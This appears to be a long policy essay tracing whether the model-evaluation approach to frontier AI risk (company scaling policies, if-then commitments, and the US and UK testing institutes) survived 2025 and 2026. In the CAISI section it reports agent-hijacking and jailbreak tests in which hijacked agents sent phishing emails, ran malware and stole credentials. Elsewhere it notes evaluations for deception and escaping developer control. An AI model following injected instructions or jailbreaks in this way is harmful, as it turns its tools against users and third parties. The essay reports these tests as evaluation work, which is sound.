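# Did the AI safety policy program built on model evaluations survive 2025?

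## What the program was, and three verdicts on what became of it

In 2023 and 2024, governments and AI companies converged on the evaluation-centered program, a policy approach to the gravest risks from advanced AI. It covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Testers would check each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The results would determine what safeguards the model needed, whether its developer could release it and, in the extreme, whether the developer could build a stronger one. By the end of 2024 the program had four working parts: the companies' own policies, testing institutes in the US and UK governments, a US executive order on reporting, and promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul.

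Political support in Washington then fell quickly. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The UK government removed "safety" from its institute's name that February, and the US Commerce Department did the same in June. Some observers have since said that the program continued under new labels, others that it kept its tests but lost its force, and others that its binding part moved to the European Union and the US states.

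### Tests tied to decisions

An early blueprint is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations to measure whether a model could do such harm if someone misused it or if it acted against its developer's intentions. They also proposed alignment evaluations to measure whether the model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. The dangerous capabilities they list include hacking, deception, acquiring weapons, building new AI systems and escaping the developer's control.

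Developers already tested models for bias and truthfulness, but the program newly tied test results to decisions about training and release. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test smaller models before a large training run, use the results to forecast what the large model might be able to do, and test again at intervals during the run. If the results were worrying, the developer should delay or pause the run, or train a weaker model. Before release, the developer would test again to help decide whether to release the model at all and with what restrictions. Outside researchers and independent auditors would check the developer's work, although Shevlane and colleagues conceded that few such auditors existed. They thought that in a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or a regulator.

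That last idea is a scaling condition, a rule that training or deploying a more capable model must wait until test results or safeguards meet a stated standard. It was the most ambitious part of the program, and the verdicts below depend a good deal on whether any such condition was ever in force.

### One commitment, from threshold to safeguard

The program usually tied tests to decisions through if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place before work or release continues. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains the idea most fully. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

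His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and few of those want to. An AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove that protection by giving the expertise to anyone with access to the model. So the commitment starts from a tripwire, the capability that triggers new duties. He defines it using a hypothetical malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep experience in the field. A model has reached the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

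Nobody can run that experiment directly, so testers approximate it. They can ask volunteers to carry out laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI model over a chat channel, see where novices get stuck, and turn those moments into quick automated tests. When Karnofsky wrote, they most often gave the model chemistry and biology questions. These tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails them is unlikely to be a useful weapons adviser, but passing doesn't show that a model is one, so the results become much harder to interpret as models improve. They can also mislead if poor prompting hides a capability or the model has memorized the answers. The suggested remedy was a buffer, which makes the safeguards due when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, without waiting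 for proof that it has crossed it.

The "then" half requires two things of the developer. First, it must ensure that even a determined user reliably fails to get the dangerous advice out of the released model. Developers can work toward this by training the model to refuse, monitoring requests, or trying to remove the knowledge from the model. A "red team" of skilled attackers then tries to get past these protections. Second, the developer must guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can undo the refusal training. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy such a model or even store it. In practice this probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

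Part of the appeal was political, since people who expected the capability soon could expect real safeguards soon, and people who doubted it would ever arrive could sign up expecting to do little more than some testing. But Karnofsky did not think companies would keep voluntary promises when large commercial opportunities were at stake. He discussed "escape clauses" that would free a company from its promise if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. In the schedule he sketched, companies and other institutions would publish commitments for a year or two, and formal standards and outside audits would follow. Governments might be ready to write the proven practices into regulation about two years on, in late 2026.

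### How the parts fit together at the end of 2024

Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. A scaling policy, also called a frontier safety framework, is a company's public document setting out capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, but the documents differed on the point that matters most here, which is how firmly each company committed to holding back a model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's framework sorted risks into four grades. The company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could develop further only those that scored "high" or below. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind left itself more discretion.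 It would decide case by case which safeguards a threshold required, and if they weren't ready in time, it could either stop work or add further protocols, such as more precise tests.

Even Anthropic's promise included an escape clause from the start, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI. The clause at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling recklessly toward catastrophe. The policy's second version widened it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

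In May 2024 the if-then form spread to most of the industry. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), AGORA's copy of the promises made at the Seoul summit, lists 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Samsung, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper this was a scaling condition for most of the world's leading developers. But each company set its own thresholds and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why, and the text set no penalty for breaking the promises. The UK government reported that 27 governments at the same summit agreed to work on shared thresholds.

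The main purpose of the new government institutes was pre-deployment testing, in which someone outside the developer tests a model before its release. The US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not include every frontier company and did not provide for informing the public about the tests.

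The reporting duty came from *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". It defined these as large, broadly applicable models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

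Since a company cannot know before training what a model will be able to do, the order used computing power as a stand-in for capability. Until the Commerce Department set a better criterion, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at that speed would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

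Developers above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of their red-team tests. Until federal guidance on red-teaming arrived, companies had to hand over the results of whatever relevant tests they had chosen to run. When the requirement took effect, Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that companies did not yet have to meet any common standard. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know systems were safe before release, but the reporting section gave officials no power to hold a release back.

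The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argued in a brief that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible shortages and production crises, and that Biden had no statutory authority for specific provisions of the order. A court could rule against the order, and the next president could cancel it with a signature.

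### The revocation and the Paris summit

Trump first signed Executive Order 14148, published as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 earlier presidential actions. The Biden administration's AI order is one line in its list. The reasons given in the opening section concern diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, not AI. Trump also told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), noted that the Biden administration had reported meeting nearly all of the AI order's deadlines by the end of 2024, and that the fate of many of those efforts was now uncertain.

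So the revocation removed the presidential mandate for reporting. It did not mention the US institute or its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it did not affect the promises companies had made in their own policies or in Seoul.

The change of tone became public three weeks later at the summit in Paris, which France called the AI Action Summit; Britain had called the 2023 one the AI Safety Summit. On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). Adamson and Madhani (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. The US institute had no place at the summit (Axios, 2025, *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*). China signed the closing declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom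 did not. A UK spokesman complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance (Newsday, 2025).

The Seoul companies had promised to publish their frameworks by this summit, so the deadline for the most widely shared if-then commitment fell at a meeting where the American delegation had set the subject aside. A speech is good evidence of priorities but weak evidence of what testers and companies did afterward, which is what the verdicts disagree about.

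### Three verdicts

According to the continuity verdict, testing capacity, access to models and actual testing persisted under new labels. The case for it is that names are easy to change, and a testing program consists of people who know how to test, agreements that give them access to models, and the tests they run. A government can keep all three while its vice president talks about opportunity. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" in a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A few days earlier, Axios had reported on a draft announcement that gave the body largely the same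 responsibilities as before.

Later federal policy offers some support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by Laura Caroli that covers events up to June 2026, finds that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 continued earlier policy by calling for an "evaluations ecosystem" and for government to lead in testing frontier models for national security risks. But Carson's verdict was narrower than the continuity verdict. He was speaking about one institute, and he added that lawmakers still had to give it enough resources and authority.

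According to the loss-of-force verdict, testing persisted, but that does not settle whether the program survived. What set the program apart was the claim that results would decide something. If a bad result carries no penalty and cannot slow the building of the next model, what survives is a research activity with government staff. Paulo Carvão of the Harvard Kennedy School came close to this view over two publications. In June 2025 he wrote that renaming the US AI Safety Institute confirmed a commitment to standards while moving the emphasis from safety to "secure innovation" (Carvao 2025). His criticism sharpened a month later, when Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the new name marked a turn toward speed and limited regulation at the expense of accountability. They still thought the renamed center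 could become a useful first piece of a more adaptive system of oversight, and they were judging federal priorities, not the whole program.

The other half of the case concerns the companies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, listed a promise not to move ahead where doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic had abandoned. Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they ended up with a more favorable view of the new policy overall, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. None of these writers states the loss-of-force verdict in full, but it follows from combining Carvão's judgment of the government with Mowshowitz's judgment of the company.

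Supporters of the relocation verdict can argue that voluntary promises were only ever a prototype for regulation, and that the regulation did arrive, from the EU and the states rather than from Washington. Anthropic took this view of its own policy in February 2026, writing that California, New York and the EU had begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and that encouraging such requirements was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". Williams and Freund likewise describe the company frameworks as a foundation for those laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that California's law, SB 53, fills a void left by Congress. CSIS found the same four duties across the state bills and the EU rules: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them.

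It is less clear how much of the program became law. According to CSIS, the most demanding state proposals failed, including a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did passed. A duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a condition on scaling. Anthropic also has a stake in claiming this success, since it did so in the same announcement that replaced its old commitments, where it admitted that other parts of its plan had not worked out. The program could have both moved into law and lost force, if the publication requirements carried over but the conditions on scaling did not.

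### Six questions that separate them

The three verdicts are hard to compare because the people who hold them are looking at different parts of the program. Asking the same six questions about each institution, company policy and law makes it easier to see where the verdicts disagree. The answers need a baseline of what powers each one had to begin with, so that a power it never had isn't counted as lost.

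| Question | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Is there capacity: staff, money and tools? | Yes, in two government institutes and several company teams, though the field was very young |
| Do outside testers get access before release? | In the United States, by agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Do testers run the tests and publish results? | They ran tests; the US agreements did not provide for publication |
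| Does the law require participation? | It required large developers to report, on a disputed legal basis; it did not require access for outside testers |
| Does a bad result have a consequence? | Only what the company's own policy promised |
| Can a result limit scaling? | Only by company promise, with escape clauses |

The continuity verdict depends on capacity, access and testing. The relocation verdict needs a legal requirement outside the federal government and, in its strong form, a consequence for bad results. The loss-of-force verdict depends on consequences and scaling, and it is harder to support because the program had little legal force to lose at the end of 2024. The order that Trump revoked had required reports but had never stopped a model, and the EU's AI Act, enacted in 2024, had duties for general-purpose models that did not yet apply. Any force the program had over scaling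 came from companies' promises and the expectation that governments would later turn them into law, and any force it lost in 2025 was mostly that expectation.

Judging this requires evidence from 2026, because an if-then commitment is barely tested until its condition is met. In September 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models were not close to the proposed tripwires. Until that changed, a company could keep its promise without giving anything up, and a government tester could work for years without producing a result that anyone wanted to ignore. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. CSIS dates a marked rise in the administration's concern about frontier AI safety to that event. The governors of California and New York signed their states' laws in September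 and December 2025, so that year provides almost no evidence of how the laws work. Under Karnofsky's schedule, binding rules were to become feasible in late 2026.

The events of 2026 support the continuity verdict only where the staff, agreements or methods involved date from before January 2025. The Congressional Research Service observes that the order on frontier models Trump signed in June 2026 includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's order. That similarity does not show that the earlier program survived, because officials under the pressure of a crisis can build something similar from scratch.

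## The US testing institute under three names

The US institute is the best evidence that the program continued, because it outlasted the executive order behind it. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It first signed agreements with developers in August 2024. If those agreements are still in force, they are a surviving part of the old program, unlike the federal measures that officials wrote from scratch in 2026.

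### What the 2024 agreements gave

AISI belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science. On 29 August 2024, AISI announced the two memoranda of understanding that gave it access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Testers who see a model before release can report a problem while the developer can still fix it or hold the model back. Access after release is also useful because people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model.

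The agreements also covered joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. AISI planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to each company. If AISI found a weakness in an OpenAI model, it could advise the company, but OpenAI would decide what to do about it, including whether to release the model. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a company could break its promise to cooperate without breaking the law.

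NIST said the planned evaluations would build on President Biden's executive order and on companies' voluntary commitments to his administration. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the agreements lost the policy they were meant to serve, but they remained in effect. By May 2026 CAISI was saying it had renegotiated them.

### The mandate of June 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the new name on 3 June and set out six tasks for the renamed body. The table compares these tasks with NIST's description of AISI from August 2024. That description is only a few sentences long, so if it omits a subject, that is weak evidence that AISI ignored it.

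| | AISI, August 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and securing commercial AI |
| Risks to test for | "A range of risk areas" | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Work with developers | Voluntary agreements covering tests, research and advice on safety improvements | Voluntary agreements, unclassified tests, and help in developing voluntary standards |
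| Foreign AI systems | No specific task | Assess their capabilities, their adoption, their security flaws and any malign foreign influence |
| Role abroad | Work with the UK institute | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; secure US dominance of international standards |

The 2025 statement still lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, all of which Biden's order had named. It omits nuclear and radiological weapons, along with the order's example of a model that evades human control. The words "such as" left CAISI free to test for these, but "demonstrable" directs testers toward harms that they can already show. Shevlane and colleagues had designed the evaluation-centered program to catch dangerous capabilities early, while a model was still in training. The statement mentions "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems only as something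 to look for in adversaries' systems.

The largest addition was a set of tasks concerning other countries. CAISI was to compare American and adversary systems, measure the adoption of foreign models, and check those models for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to take control. It was also to represent American interests against foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. The EU was then preparing duties for general-purpose models, so the federal office that tested models was also expected to resist some of the laws that might give such tests legal weight.

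Lutnick complained in the announcement that "censorship and regulations" had operated "under the guise of national security", yet he made national security the standard for CAISI's own tests. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, took the statement to mean that the department would keep its safety concerns but put more emphasis on innovation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming more than cosmetic. The task list supports both readings, since the core testing work remains but the reasons for it have changed.

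A week after the announcement, the acting director of NIST told an advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside NIST, according to the slides in *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025). In July, the administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to research and publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

### What CAISI published

The first large product of that instruction appeared on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI ran them on 19 benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for scoring different models in the same way. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

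The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35 percent less on average.

The security results were more striking. CAISI built agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task, and exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them from that task. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow these instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusal training, R1-0528 complied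 with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

Of everything CAISI published, the jailbreak test is closest to the original program, because it resembles the red-team tests in Karnofsky's if-then commitments. But DeepSeek's models were already in wide use, so the practical result was only a warning to their users. Lutnick said the findings showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", and announced that American AI "dominates".

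In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI tested it on eight capability benchmarks and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, Kimi scored 40.0 and GPT-5 73.5. On SMT 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Kimi scored 93.1 and GPT-5 91.8.

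CAISI called Kimi only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics. That description fits the hacking benchmark Cybench, where the two models tied, better than it fits CVE-Bench, a second hacking benchmark, where Kimi scored 50.5 and V3.1 scored 36.7. CAISI also tested Kimi for political censorship. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7 percent when they were in English.

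CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is the most careful of the three. It used nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI fixed the list in advance so that it could not pick benchmarks by their results. Two of the nine were not public, so their answers are much less likely to have been in a model's training data. The table shows some of the scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
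|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning; not public) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall capability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

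The overall score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. On this scale, Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given task are about three times as high. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek, which makes its odds about twelve times as high.

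CAISI concluded that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek had reported that it was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had first reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a mistake in its own set-up.

The two accounts differ mainly because they rest on different benchmarks. V4 Pro nearly matches Opus 4.6 on well-known public questions but falls well behind on the private tests. This gap could mean that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public benchmarks, but the private tests also include longer practical tasks, which may just be harder for V4 Pro. It cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI compared.

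These evaluations are good evidence that technical capacity survived the renaming. CAISI built private benchmarks, committed to its methods in advance and caught a developer choosing tests that flattered its model, all of which takes competent staff. The evaluations are much weaker evidence about access, because CAISI could download V4 Pro and run it on cloud computers without DeepSeek's permission, and it used the American models for comparison. Neither the Kimi nor the V4 Pro evaluation tested whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, although CAISI's mandate covers both dangers. The headline finding, an eight-month lag, is about competition with China, while the 2023 program was concerned with whether a given model was safe to release.

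### More agreements, then an end to public reports

Access to American models grew in the same week, when CAISI announced agreements on 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provided for evaluations before deployment (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, then had announced agreements, up from two at the end of 2024.

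The new terms were also more demanding in one respect than early access alone. Developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The finished product may refuse to discuss nerve agents, so testers can properly measure what information it could give about them only on a version that doesn't refuse.

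MeriTalk reported at the same time that CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI "to reflect Trump administration priorities", so the agreements survived in altered form. The quoted phrase does not make clear whether the companies still receive advice on safety improvements, which was the only way AISI's findings could influence a release. Cooperation with Britain also continued, and NIST lists a joint exercise by CAISI and the UK institute among its news.

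About a month later, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Trump's new executive order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies. The order set up classified tests led by the National Security Agency, and some officials thought this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A week earlier, OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen CAISI.

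The instruction came amid worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There is a reasonable case for keeping some of those results secret, because a detailed account of what a model can attack is useful to attackers. The case is much weaker for mathematics scores. The pause also conflicted with the Action Plan's instruction, issued less than a year earlier, to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The White House also finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

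### Money and directors

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The figure comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026, which describes the division as tiny and mentions departures. The government was spending this little on the work when five of the largest AI developers had agreed to give it access to their models. A single figure cannot show whether funding rose or fell after 2024.

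Elizabeth Kelly, then the director, announced the agreements in August 2024. ABC News recounts that the government hired a new director in April 2026 and fired him within days. Chris Fall took over and announced the May agreements, calling "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. He resigned in July after roughly three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

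In 2026 two of the institute's directors left within about four months, and it then had no full-time director. A testing body can run for some time on skilled staff and signed agreements, so these changes do not refute the conclusion that the institute has continued. They matter more when a developer wants to release a model in which testers have found something alarming, because someone senior has to take the finding to people who can act on it.

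### A third name, and a line to the White House

The institute's third name, CAISSI, followed a change in the president's terminology. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and federal agencies began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NASA revised an explanatory page, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), and noted there that it was updating its communications because of the order. A day after the signing, NIST revised its topic page on AI, which is now titled *Super intelligence*. The change from CAISI to CAISSI is therefore weaker evidence of a change in the institute's work than the 2025 renaming, which came with a new list of tasks.

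The more important change that autumn was in who gave the institute its instructions. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said there had been coordination problems with the Commerce Department and that CAISSI's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI.

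According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the institute with him six months earlier, around April. If that is right, Cairncross had already been invited to help run CAISI when, in June, he helped order it to stop publishing. The White House's involvement would then have begun before the institute took its third name, around the time the government fired the new director.

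In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. The October report instead described a planned transfer of three people. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but they agree on the direction of the change, and one of the October sources was a White House official.

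Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argued that such work should be left to nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Others thought a closer connection to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership.

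CAISSI never had the independence of a court. It belongs to a department whose head serves at the president's pleasure, and Lutnick had already used the DeepSeek evaluation to promote American products. Its findings were protected mostly by custom. NIST had a long reputation for neutral measurement, and outsiders could check the published methods. The pause on reports took away that outside check, and answering directly to White House staff weakens the reputation for neutrality. But CAISSI has no authority of its own, so it needs the attention of officials who do. If Kratsios and Cairncross wanted to hold back a dangerous model, CAISSI's results would help them do it, though outsiders would have trouble telling whether they had used the results or suppressed them.

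### Did a test result ever change a release?

Access to models is the easiest part of the 2024 institute to trace into 2026. The original two developers stayed, three more joined, and testing before release remained the stated purpose. The institute stayed in NIST at least until the October plan, and its published evaluations show that the technical work continued, though it is harder to say how many of the 2024 staff remained to do it. The continuity verdict is therefore largely right about the institute's capacity, access and testing up to the spring of 2026, and the new agreements gave it wider access than AISI had at the end of 2024.

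The published results did not affect whether any model was released. Kimi K2 Thinking and the DeepSeek models were already public when CAISI reported on them, and no American office could have recalled an open-weight model from the people who had downloaded it. The effect of pre-release tests on American models is harder to judge. The 2024 agreements existed partly so that testers could suggest improvements, and developers may well have fixed weaknesses the testers found. Such fixes would be a real benefit, but they would fall short of holding a model back, as the program had promised to do.

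In the best-known release decision of early 2026, Anthropic first gave Mythos only to a limited group of organizations so that they could look for security vulnerabilities. In June it released a public version with additional guardrails. Gizmodo describes the staged release as the company's own choice and does not mention a government test result behind it. CAISI had no power to require the delay or to prevent an immediate release.

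The Associated Press compared CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. CAISSI still tests models, but it has not shared new results with the public since June 2026, and the standards it helps develop are voluntary. A federal directive took two of Anthropic's models offline that month, but the authority for it came from outside the institute's voluntary agreements.

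## The UK AI Security Institute

Like its American counterpart, the UK institute cannot block a model's release. It has a far larger budget, however, and in December 2026 it was still publishing results from pre-release tests, six months after US officials paused the American reports. That makes it a better test of what a government can achieve with expertise and access alone. The institute goes by AISI, as the American one did until June 2025.

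### A new name and a narrower remit

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's name change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

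The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it listed social harms such as bias and misinformation among the risks to explore. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the original. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the team had focused on security from the start. If Hogarth was right, ministers mostly cut subjects that the researchers had spent little time on.

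The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, objected to the change for different reasons. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* described the defense partnership as a sign that the government was turning toward military and national security uses of frontier AI, and warned that the models' vulnerabilities made such uses a security risk.

The subjects the institute kept matter more to the evaluation-centered program than those it dropped. Ten days after Munich, Kyle set out the institute's role in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In the copy on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records, he promised tests of models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and said risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Unlike the US Commerce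 Department four months later, Britain explicitly kept loss of control within its institute's remit, and much of the institute's most important work in 2026 was on that subject.

On the same day, the government announced a separate agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. This made the government a possible customer of a company whose models its institute tests. The institute was not lenient with Anthropic afterward, as its account of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model shows.

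### Money, staff and access

The Associated Press's comparison with the American institute's $10 million implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. The government started the institute's predecessor, a task force, with a lump sum of £100 million in 2023, so the two figures don't show whether annual funding rose or fell after the renaming. In its November 2026 Budget, the government allotted another £500 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Only part of that is for testing frontier AI, and the rest is for building AI-powered cyber defenses and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

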